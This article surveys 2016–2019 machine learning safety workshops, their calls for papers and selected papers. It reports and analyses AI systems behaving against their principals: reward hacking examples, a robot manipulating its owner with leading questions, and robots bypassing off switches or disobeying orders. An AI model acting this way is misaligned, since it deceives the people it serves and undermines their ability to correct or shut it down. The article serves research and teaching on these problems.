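# Conference workshops on reliable and safe machine learning, 2016 to 2019

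## How conference workshops work, and the state of safety research in 2016

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and a system that does well on its developers' tests can still fail when people use it elsewhere. Between 2016 and 2019, a small group of researchers organized one-day workshops on this problem and on the related problem of making a system pursue what people intend when nobody can write the intention down exactly. They held the workshops at the field's main conferences: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, abbreviated NeurIPS from 2018) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

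Three of the meetings were called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". The fourth, in December 2017, was called "Aligned Artificial Intelligence", and a successor, "Safe Machine Learning", took place in 2019. Over the same years, researchers in computer security and in robustness (the study of how well a system performs when its inputs change) ran their own workshops. The table lists both kinds.

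| Date | City | Conference | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2016 | New York | ICML | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
| 9 December 2016 | Barcelona | NIPS | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
| 11 August 2017 | Sydney | ICML | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild |
| 8 December 2017 | Long Beach | NIPS | Machine Learning and Computer Security |
| 9 December 2017 | Long Beach | NIPS | Aligned Artificial Intelligence |
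| December 2018 | Montreal | NeurIPS | Workshop on Security in Machine Learning |
| 6 May 2019 | New Orleans | ICLR | Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance |
| 14 or 15 June 2019 | Long Beach | ICML | Workshop on the Security and Privacy of Machine Learning |
| 14 or 15 June 2019 | Long Beach | ICML | Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning |
| 13 or 14 December 2019 | Vancouver | NeurIPS | Safety and Robustness in Decision-making |

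The 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop was at ICLR. In its invitation to workshop organizers for that year, ICLR announced that it was "introducing workshops", which it described as informal gatherings of people with similar interests.

### What a workshop is

Volunteers start a workshop by writing a proposal. For its 2016 conference in New York, ICML asked for a title, an abstract, the workshop's motivation and expected outcomes, the names of invited speakers, the funding status and a draft timetable. Proposals were due on 12 February, the workshop chairs and conference organizers promised answers by 18 March, and the workshops met on 23 and 24 June. The conference handled registration for accepted workshops. Their organizers decided the format, style and content, "largely autonomous from the main conference". This independence probably mattered a good deal for a subject that few of the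 main conference's reviewers worked on, because the organizers themselves decided which papers were on topic.

Workshop days follow a common pattern. NIPS (2016) allowed seven hours, split between morning and afternoon, in rooms that mostly held up to 300 people, and advised no more than 12 talks. Organizers ask some people, often well-known researchers, to give invited talks, which don't require a submitted paper. For contributed talks, they choose submitted papers that they want the whole room to hear about, and an author presents each one. Most other accepted papers get a poster, a large printed sheet that the author stands beside to explain the work to whoever stops. Many workshops add a panel discussion, and NIPS gave preference to proposals that kept a good part of the day for open discussion.

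Workshop papers are short. Organizers describe the work they want in a public notice called a call for papers. *SafeML2019*, the call for ICLR's New Orleans workshop, set a limit of four pages for extended abstracts and stated that reviewers need not read further. *CfP*, the call for a 2016 NIPS workshop on nonconvex optimization, set the same limit. Four pages is about right for the first results and half-finished ideas that workshops are meant for. Volunteers review the submissions quickly, and the New Orleans organizers allowed four weeks between the deadline and the decisions.

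Workshop papers are also usually non-archival, meaning that the workshop publishes no formal proceedings and authors can still publish the work elsewhere. The main conferences generally reject papers that have already been published, so presenting a poster at a workshop with proceedings would usually rule out a full conference paper on the same work. The New Orleans organizers promised only to post accepted papers on their website, and they let authors submit the same work to another venue at the same time. Organizers of a 2017 NIPS workshop on approximate inference put a notice above their list of papers saying that it was not a proceedings. The drawback is that workshop papers receive only a light review, and later versions may differ.

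In its guidance for 2019 workshop proposers, NeurIPS named two goals for workshops, which were to help a subfield settle what its common problems are and to bring people with shared interests together into a community. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which co-sponsored the Barcelona workshop, wrote that regular workshops embed safety research in the wider field and provide a publication venue. As a sponsor, CSER had reason to view the workshops favourably, and "publication venue" is a generous description of a meeting without proceedings. But the point about embedding seems right, because a student could present an unusual paper on shutdown buttons in the same building and the same week as papers on image recognition.

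Organizers must propose a workshop afresh each time, and NeurIPS told them in 2019 that belonging to an existing series "neither helps nor hinders". When several strong proposals covered similar ground, the chairs would pick one and let its organizers decide whether to merge with the others. A series also had to bring in organizers who had not done the job before. ICML listed novelty among its nine criteria that year. NIPS and ICML gave each workshop four free registrations a day but did not pay for speakers' travel, so organizers had to find outside money. A series can therefore end simply because nobody writes the next proposal or raises the funds.

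### The basic technical terms

Most machine learning relies on the assumption that training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or IID). Suppose a team collects 10,000 images of handwritten digits, shuffles them, trains a classifier on 8,000 and tests it on the other 2,000. Shuffling makes the two sets alike, so the error rate on the 2,000 is a fair estimate for further digits from the same source, but not for digits from another country's postal service.

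Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to train a system and the data it receives in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speech recognition system that was trained on clean recordings. It does very poorly on noisy ones, and often reports high confidence in its wrong answers. Test results can also be misleading if the test recordings differ from those in use. Suppose a recognizer gets 5% of words wrong in a quiet room and 40% in a noisy street. If a tenth of the test recordings are noisy, the measured error is 8.5%. If half of the recordings in actual use are noisy, the same recognizer has an error of 22.5%.

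Amodei and colleagues write $p_0$ for the training distribution and $p^*$ for the distribution in use. They want the model to perform well on $p^*$ often and to detect when it is performing badly. A standard remedy is to weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. In the invented case, every noisy recording would count five times and every quiet one about 0.56 times, which recovers the true figure of 22.5%. However, the training data must include some noisy recordings to reweight, and the estimates become very unstable when the two distributions differ greatly. The method also assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, which nobody can check without labelled data from the new setting.

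Distribution shift does more damage when a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches how the data really arise. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, the best line for one stretch fits the next stretch poorly, so a model that looked adequate in training can be badly wrong a little further along. If the model family contained the true curve, that curve would be the best fit for both stretches.

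An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. Because an opponent chooses these inputs to find the worst case, a model's average performance on typical inputs is little help. Krakovna (2017), in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, reported that such changes had begun to work in physical form, so that an attacker could print an altered image and fool the classifier with a photograph of the print. Researchers specify what a defence is supposed to withstand by stating a threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For example, the attacker might have a copy of the classifier, be able to alter any pixel slightly, and want a stop sign to be classified as something else.

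"Slightly" is usually defined in terms of a norm-bounded perturbation, a change whose size, measured by a norm, stays within a set limit. The change $\delta$ is a list of numbers, one per pixel value. For $\delta = (3, -4, 0)$, the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute change to any one value, is 4, and the Euclidean norm is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. This change is therefore within a limit of 4 under the maximum norm but not under the Euclidean norm. A classifier $f$ is robust at an input $x$, within a limit $\varepsilon$, if $f(x + \delta) = f(x)$ for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$.

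If a model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights $w_i$, then an attacker who can change each input by up to $\varepsilon$ can change the sum by up to $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A modest colour photograph has some 150,000 inputs, so tiny changes can add up to a large one. However, the norm of the change only approximates what a person would notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large norm and no visible difference, and a real attacker need not stay within the limit.

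The remaining terms concern a system's goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the result and receives a numerical score from a rule called the reward function. A designer might give a cleaning robot one point for every minute its camera detects no mess. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, as this robot could by switching off its camera. Amodei and colleagues use similar examples throughout their paper. In one, the designer rewards bleach consumption because cleaning usually involves bleach, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law: a measure that normally tracks a goal well enough stops doing so when someone optimizes the measure itself.

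The robot is fictional, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also cites an older experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. The paper acknowledged that such problems might not arise in the fairly simple systems of 2016, or that engineers could fix them in testing without much harm. Its concern was with agents that had more options and acted over longer periods.

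Hand-written reward functions are easy to get wrong, and one alternative is to infer them from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour it observes. For example, someone who always walks around a vase presumably wants it intact. This is one route to value alignment, the broader aim of making a system's objective match what its users or society want.

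### Near-term and long-term safety

In 2016, researchers mostly divided safety questions into near-term and long-term. Near-term safety meant the failures of existing systems, such as a speech recognizer that fails on accented speech. Long-term safety meant the risks from much more capable future systems, which the public associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both from outside machine learning. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The two camps disagreed about which questions were researchable at least as much as about what was dangerous. In *Transcript*, a podcast for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) described how speaker after speaker at that summer's White House meetings on AI insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then presented work on control, transparency and bias that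 seemed to her relevant to long-term issues as well.

Reliability looked like a concern that engineers of self-driving cars could share with people who worry about machines that outthink their makers. The call for papers for the New York workshop, Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, opened with a question relevant to both groups, which was how anyone can be confident that a system that has performed well so far will keep doing so when its inputs are new or hostile. Dario Amodei argued for the overlap in an interview on Conn's podcast, where he said he thought the scenarios Bostrom describes are what side effects and reward hacking would look like in an extremely powerful system. He called his difference with the long-term camp tactical, because he wanted problems on which a researcher could run a test, see which part of the worry was real, and try again.

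There was serious reason to doubt that near-term and long-term safety research would overlap completely. Taylor (2016), in a research agenda on the long-term side, held that a solution must also work for systems far more capable than today's, and that a solution is unsatisfactory if it depends on the system not knowing something it could discover. Amodei and colleagues had described a technique with this weakness. A designer can plant a deliberate flaw as a trip wire and sound an alarm when the agent exploits it, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trap, avoid it and do damage elsewhere. How much the two sides could share therefore depended on the technique, and a good result on a 2016 system could not show that the technique would work on a far more capable one.

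Events in one week of June 2016 drew attention to machine learning safety. On 22 June Google announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning systems. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) presented the paper as a practical alternative to a debate that had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The New York workshop met on 23 June, and its organizers included Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper.

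On 28 June the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Carnegie Mellon University held a public meeting on safety and control for AI, the third of four such events that year. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) announced 17 technical experts for the meeting. Amodei had spoken at the university's technical session the day before, and Tom Dietterich, another organizer of the New York workshop, was listed as a speaker for the public meeting.

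## The ICML workshops in New York in 2016 and Sydney in 2017, and what the calls for papers asked for

The first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop met on Thursday 23 June 2016 in the Empire room of the Marriott Marquis in New York. It was one of twelve workshops ICML scheduled that day. The organizers were Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford; Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University; Adrian Weller of Cambridge; and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on the long-term risks of AI.

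Dietterich, Critch and Taylor also spoke at MIRI's colloquium series that summer. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the session on specifying preferences drew more excitement and activity than any other. Taylor's talk, listed for 3 June in MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, was about how to direct a very capable system towards useful goals if it were built with methods similar to the machine learning of the time. Some of the New York organizers were therefore already working on value alignment, although their call for papers barely mentioned it.

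Steinhardt posted that call on 5 April 2016, with a deadline of 1 May. The organizers wanted methods that were principled or came with performance guarantees, and were most interested in cases where the inputs are very unfamiliar or failure would have serious consequences.

After a second workshop in Barcelona that December, the series returned to ICML on 11 August 2017. ICML (2017) lists the location as room C4.7 of the Sydney convention centre and the organizers as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli, both at Berkeley, Steinhardt, and Weller. Steinhardt and Weller were the only people who organized all three workshops. The organizers set two deadlines, 16 June for authors who needed an early decision to arrange travel and 17 July for everyone else. Second-round decisions were due on 31 July. Papers could be up to four pages long, excluding references, and reviewers could see who had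 written them.

### How the list of questions grew

The New York call listed three subjects, the Barcelona call five and the Sydney call seven. The conferences also published short abstracts of the Barcelona and Sydney workshops on their websites, but these left out some of the subjects in the calls.

| Subject | New York call | Barcelona call | Barcelona abstract | Sydney call | Sydney abstract |
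|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In passing |
| Awareness | Under other headings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value learning or value alignment | One clause, under adaptation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reward hacking | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Human factors | No | No | No | Yes | In passing |

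### Robustness and adaptation

On robustness, the New York organizers asked how to make a system withstand inputs that are new or that an opponent may have chosen. They also asked what to do when the training data depend on the system's own behaviour or on the behaviour of others. A lender has this problem if it lends only to applicants its model approves. It never finds out whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so collecting more data may never correct a mistaken rule for rejecting people.

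In the Barcelona call, Steinhardt and his co-organizers added a case in which users react to changes in the system and may behave strategically. The lender's applicants might learn that the model penalizes people with many credit cards and close a few accounts before applying. Their ability to repay is unchanged, but the number of cards now predicts it less well.

The Barcelona organizers also added misspecified models and corrupted training data as topics. A few bad records can greatly distort the results of a method that treats all its data as equally reliable. For example, if 1,000 people earn 30,000 each and someone adds one false record of 30 million, the average rises to almost 60,000, while the median stays at 30,000. Finding similarly robust replacements for the methods that train large models is much harder than replacing an average with a median. The Sydney organizers kept the Barcelona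 robustness questions unchanged.

Adaptation covered large changes in a system's surroundings. The New York call gave the extreme case of zero overlap between the training and test distributions, which the later calls softened to low overlap. The difference matters for the remedy of reweighting the training examples. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training examples come from a type of situation that makes up half of actual use. Each of the 100 gets a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5. A common estimate of how many equally weighted examples such a set is worth is

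$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which here comes to about 396. The team has 10,000 examples but, for this purpose, about as much information as 396 would give. With zero overlap, the system needs some other source of knowledge, such as an assumption about what stays the same between the two settings.

All three calls also mentioned shifts in the underlying prediction function, where the right answer for a given input changes. A phrase that once marked an email as spam might start appearing in ordinary messages.

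The last adaptation question was how an autonomous agent should act in a radically new context. In the New York version, Steinhardt and his co-organizers added "especially given uncertainty about the loss function". The loss function is the numerical penalty that training is meant to minimize. This clause is the only place in the New York call where the organizers raised the possibility that a system might have to act while its goal was uncertain. In the Barcelona call, they removed the clause from adaptation and put a very similar question under a new heading, value learning.

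### Awareness and monitoring

Awareness, which became a separate subject in the Barcelona call, is a system's ability to detect when it can no longer make reliable predictions. The organizers asked whether a system could detect strange inputs and respond cautiously, and whether it could detect that it needed retraining or that its model might be misspecified or poorly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct.

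A system's caution depends on how well calibrated its confidence is. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 100 and asking a person carries a loss of 5. The system should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%. If it estimates that chance at 2% when the true figure is 20%, it goes ahead with an expected loss of 20, four times the loss from asking. This is most likely to happen on unfamiliar inputs, because the model's confidence was checked only on familiar ones.

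Researchers already called part of this problem "learning with rejection", in which an algorithm can decline to answer in exchange for a fixed penalty. It was one of the main subjects of Picky Learners, an ICML workshop scheduled for the same day in Sydney. The Picky Learners organizers presented rejection as one way to reduce the resources needed to process data, while the Reliable Machine Learning organizers were asking about it for cases like surgery, where the main harm comes from wrong answers.

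On monitoring, the human counterpart to awareness, the New York organizers asked how people could judge for themselves whether a large system still works well, and how to give them tools to intervene. The later calls asked more plainly how to monitor large systems and what tools can help when things go wrong.

Scale makes this difficult even when the people checking are careful. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and its staff check a random 1,000. If the error rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of errors in the sample rises from one to two. But a sample from the unchanged system would contain two or more errors about a quarter of the time, so the staff couldn't tell from one day's sample that the error rate had risen, although the system was making 1,000 extra mistakes a day.

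Checking is harder still when the people doing it can't tell a good decision from a bad one. MIRI reported that participants at the summer colloquium discussed a remote version of this problem: whether ideas from complexity theory could help a powerful AI system communicate complicated beliefs and reasons to humans. One of these ideas was the interactive proof, in which a checker with little computing power tests a much stronger prover's claims by asking unpredictable questions that are likely to expose a false one. Nobody had such a method for a trained neural network. The New York call did not specifically ask for one, but its monitoring question was broad enough to include it.

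### Value alignment, reward hacking and human factors

The Barcelona organizers asked three questions under the heading of value learning: how a system with complicated requirements could learn a value function that balances everything relevant, how it should act while uncertain about that function, and how to make sure the system reflects its users' values. The Sydney organizers repeated all three word for word but changed the heading to value alignment. In reinforcement learning, "value function" usually means the total reward an agent can expect from a given situation. The organizers used the term more loosely, for whatever should matter in the system's decisions.

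A hypothetical delivery robot shows why the uncertainty matters. Crossing a lawn would save time worth 1 to the owner, but there is a 10% chance that the owner would mind the damage, which would then be a loss of 20. A robot that acts on the most likely preference will cross, even though the expected value of crossing is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (1 - 20) = -1$ and the value of going round is 0. If the robot can ask first, and asking reduces the value by 0.2, then asking is the best choice. It would cross only if the owner didn't mind, for an expected gain of $0.9 \times 1 - 0.2 = 0.7$. The hard part is estimating the 10% and the 20, since a robot whose model doesn't include people caring about lawns won't ask.

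Reward hacking was a new topic in the Sydney call. Steinhardt and his co-organizers asked how to make a system's objective immune to it. They linked to an OpenAI post about a boat-racing game in which an agent collected points by circling through the same targets and never finished the race. Immunity is a demanding standard because it would have to hold against every strategy the agent might find, including ones the designers never thought of.

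The robustness and value questions also overlap most clearly here. A reward function learned from people is itself a trained model, and it can be wrong on inputs unlike its training data. An agent that maximizes this reward will tend to seek out situations where the function scores it too highly, so it acts much like an adversary to the reward model even though nobody intends an attack.

The Sydney organizers added human factors because people interact with a deployed system and adapt to it. They asked how this affects the guarantees a designer can give, and what happens if the people are suboptimal or even adversarial. Suppose a system hands the hardest 5% of its cases to a person who is assumed to get 99% of them right, so that errors on those cases affect 0.05% of all decisions. If the person habitually approves whatever the system suggests and is right only 80% of the time, that rate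 rises twentyfold to 1%, although the software is the same. Human mistakes also complicate value alignment. A system that learns from someone who often misses the same turning might conclude that the person prefers the longer route.

### The calls and the conference abstracts

The abstract for the NIPS workshop in Barcelona, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, lists four aspects of the subject: robustness, awareness, adaptation and monitoring. The workshop's call for papers adds value learning. The abstract for the ICML workshop of the same name in Sydney lists only robustness, awareness and adaptation. It mentions monitoring and human factors in a later sentence, but leaves out value alignment and reward hacking. The closest either abstract comes to mentioning values is describing adaptation as "to new situations or objectives".

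There is little evidence that the organizers hid the more speculative subjects from the conferences. They sent the full lists of subjects to public mailing lists. The Sydney abstract is identical to the opening paragraph of the Sydney call, directly above the seven headings. Its descriptions of the three aspects match those in the Barcelona abstract almost word for word, so the organizers probably reused the older text and left out monitoring. The Barcelona abstract shares a phrase about "novel and potentially adversarial input distributions" with the New York call, and may be a draft from before the organizers added value learning to the list.

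But the organizers did revise the paragraph for Sydney. They replaced causal inference and multi-agent systems with reinforcement learning, game theory and cognitive science in the list of fields they hoped to attract, so they could have mentioned value alignment but didn't. They may have thought that reliability was easier to explain to a general machine learning audience, or that three aspects were enough for a summary, but the texts don't show which.

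The general language of the calls moved in the opposite direction from their lists of questions. In New York, Steinhardt and his colleagues wrote of making AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run". The Barcelona call instead raised a concern about systems that grow in autonomy until human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible. The Sydney call includes neither phrase and opens with self-driving cars and surgical assistants. It does not contain the word "safety", although it has the most questions about objectives and human values.

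Two responses suggest that this mixture appealed to people with different interests. Sébastien Destercke, a computer scientist at Compiègne in France, forwarded the Sydney call to a mailing list on imprecise probability and especially recommended its robustness aspects. The Future of Life Institute, reviewing NIPS 2016 from a safety perspective, wrote that the Barcelona workshop "also covered long-term problems", whereas two other events had focused on near-term issues. These responses concern two different workshops and don't establish how most people saw the series. But someone who knew the Sydney workshop only from the conference programme would have had little reason to expect a discussion of human values there.

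### Speakers and papers

No list of speakers or accepted papers has been found for either the New York or the Sydney workshop. The 2016 programme book gives only the names and rooms of ICML's workshops. The 2017 book gives the organizers and abstract for Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild but no timetable, and nine of the eleven workshops on 11 August have none. Both calls gave the address of a separate workshop website, where organizers would usually post such details. It is therefore unclear which of the seven Sydney subjects attracted papers, or whether anyone submitted work on reward hacking.

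Another New York workshop on the same day is better documented because its organizers put its papers online. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) list five invited speakers, including Percy Liang. Interpretability, the study of how to make a model's behaviour understandable to people, is closely related to the question about monitoring in the New York call.

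The interpretability workshop also returned in Sydney, on 10 August 2017, with Weller among its organizers. Several of its papers addressed questions from the call for papers for the Reliable Machine Learning workshop, held the next day. One introduced the π-machine, which takes a record of a system's behaviour and searches for a short, readable program that would account for it. The search combines gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, with A*, a classic algorithm for finding the shortest path through a set of options. In tests on a DQN, a type of reinforcement learning agent that plays games, the π-machine could find interpretable programs efficiently from individual records, according to the abstract in ICML's programme book. A program that fits one record may not predict what the agent does in a new situation, which could make it unreliable for monitoring.

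Phillips, Chang and Friedler presented a paper at the same workshop about active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label for it. They adapted LIME, which explains a complicated model's prediction by fitting a simple model to its behaviour on similar inputs, to explain these choices instead. They also defined uncertainty bias, the gap between a model's confidence on one subgroup and its confidence on another, and used it to confirm that their explanations correctly showed which subgroups the model was choosing examples from. This measure is relevant to awareness because a model's average confidence can look reasonable even when the model is far less confident about one group of people.

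The autonomous vehicles workshop, also on 10 August, dealt with reliability in one of the applications that the call named. Its organizers expected at least 200 participants. Min Sun of National Tsing Hua University described adapting a model that labels the parts of a street scene to four cities on three continents, a practical example of distributional shift. Amar Shah of Cambridge argued that how well a self-driving system estimates its own uncertainty is as important as its accuracy, and that engineers were overlooking this. Neither talk's abstract mentions whether the car has the right objective, a question that the Reliable Machine Learning organizers had included in their call along with distributional shift and calibration.

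## Barcelona, December 2016: papers on rewards, shutdown and catastrophic mistakes

Krakovna (2016) picked out three papers from the Barcelona workshop as relevant to long-term safety in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, published less than three weeks after the workshop. Two address questions from the value learning part of the call for papers, namely how an agent should learn its goal while it is already acting and whether it should let people switch it off. The third is about agents that repeat disastrous mistakes they had learned to avoid, which is a case of distributional shift that the agent itself causes.

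### Learning a reward while maximizing it

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a reward function from behaviour it observes but does not affect. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike's workshop paper, "Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning", deals with an agent that infers the reward and maximizes it at the same time. Its actions therefore affect the evidence that determines which reward it maximizes. Armstrong and Leike studied the incentives this creates, including an incentive to manipulate the learning, according to Krakovna.

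An invented example shows where that incentive comes from. A household robot does not know whether its owner wants the house cleaned or the garden weeded, and considers the two equally likely. Because the robot is better at cleaning, cleaning is worth 10 to an owner who wants it, while weeding is worth only 4 to an owner who wants that. Doing the wrong job is worth nothing. The robot can ask a neutral question, which the owner always answers truthfully, or a leading question that suggests cleaning. If asked the leading question, an owner who wants weeding has an 80% chance of agreeing to cleaning anyway. The robot takes the answer at face value.

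| Question | Chance that the owner says "cleaning" | Score the robot expects | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | 7 |
| Leading | 90% | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4 |

A robot that maximizes its expected score will ask a leading question if it predicts the answers correctly and scores itself by the reward function it ends up with. An easy goal gives it a higher expected score than a hard one, so it asks the question that leads to the easy goal and leaves its owner worse off, even if nobody programmed it to deceive.

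Krakovna wrote that Armstrong and Leike discussed some ways to reduce the incentive, but did not say what they were. In the example, one remedy is to have the robot allow for the effect of its own question. If it takes the 80% into account, hearing "cleaning" in reply to the leading question should raise its probability for cleaning from 50% only to 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. It then expects a score of 0.9 × 0.556 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4, which matches the real value to the owner, so it asks the neutral question. This works because the robot can no longer choose a question that will, on average, shift its belief in a particular direction. However, the robot needs a good model of how people respond. If it wrongly believed that people always answer leading questions truthfully, it would see no difference between the two questions and might ask the leading one because it was shorter.

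Another remedy is for the designer to set the neutral question in advance, so that the robot can't choose its evidence. But the robot then also can't ask a useful follow-up question that the designer didn't think of.

### The off-switch game

Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell presented the poster "Should Robots Have Off Switches?". Krakovna said it examined some adverse effects of giving agents an incentive to comply in the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had set out this game in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the month before the workshop. The game is a variant of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot both work towards the person's reward but only the person knows what it is.

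The game is a response to the argument that a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it usually can't achieve the goal once switched off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to remove this reason by altering the robot's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. At best they could make the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the robot uncertain about the utility function and let it treat the person's decision as evidence about that function.

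The robot moves first. It can take an action immediately, without consulting the person, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either switches it off or lets it go ahead. The person knows the action's value to them, $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over $U$.

| Robot's choice | Payoff if the person presses the switch | Payoff if the person does not |
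|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Propose and wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of its other two choices:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least zero. Because this person blocks the action only when it would be bad, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

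Suppose that the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. Waiting for a rational person is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so $\Delta$ is 4. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ in either case, waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times (1-e) \times 10 + 0.2 \times e \times (-20) = 8 - 12e.$$

Deferring to this person therefore raises the expected value as long as $e$ is below one third. If they err 10% of the time, the expected value rises to 6.8. If they decide by tossing a coin, it falls to 2, half of what the robot would achieve by ignoring them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer its passenger an off switch.

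The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it will tolerate. If it thinks the chance of harm is 1% instead of 20%, it expects 9.7 from acting at once and $9.9 - 10.1e$ from waiting, so it defers only to people who err less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is certain of $U$ has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

A constant error rate is a crude model of people, who are usually more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a "noisily rational" person, with

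$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger $\beta$ means more random decisions. In the example, with $\beta = 10$, the person blocks the good action 27% of the time but allows the harmful one only 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 5.4. With $\beta = 20$ it is worth 3.9, just less than acting at once.

They also derived a general condition for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

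$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the person's knowledge adds, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if it were overruled at random. If the person's decisions are unrelated to $U$, the first term is zero and waiting can't help.

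In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when it was as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on the robot having a reasonable model of the person and the action, which seems to be the approach's most serious weakness. If a faulty model puts the 20% chance of harm in the earlier example at 1%, and the person errs 5% of the time, the robot calculates that waiting is worth about 9.4 and acting at once 9.7, so it bypasses the switch. The true values are 7.4 for waiting and 4 for acting. The robot therefore bypasses the switch when it is confident and wrong, which is when somebody would most want to use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such misspecified models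 to future work. They also noted that their robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled people with limited reasoning ability and still found that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about their utility.

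### When disobedience pays

The three researchers behind the poster returned to the costs of compliance in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), written with Anca Dragan, also of Berkeley. The paper replaced the single decision with a series of orders. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as a journey's duration and price. The person knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from the orders. The robot's uncertainty shrinks as the orders accumulate, whereas the off-switch game took it as given.

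Milli and colleagues measured the robot's obedience (the probability that it follows an order) and its "autonomy advantage" (the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying). They proved that an ideal robot's expected advantage is never negative, and that it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, as it learns the weights, it comes to follow orders only when they call for the best available action. The worse the person's decisions, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn, because bad orders are poor evidence of the weights.

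All of this assumes that the robot has the right model, and the more useful half of the paper covers what happens when it doesn't. Much depends on how the robot estimates the weights. One simple method is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable. A robot that uses it will follow the first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice, and no other robot that acts on estimated weights is more obedient at that point. Unlike the ideal robot, it also behaves the same whether or not it is right about how error-prone the person is.

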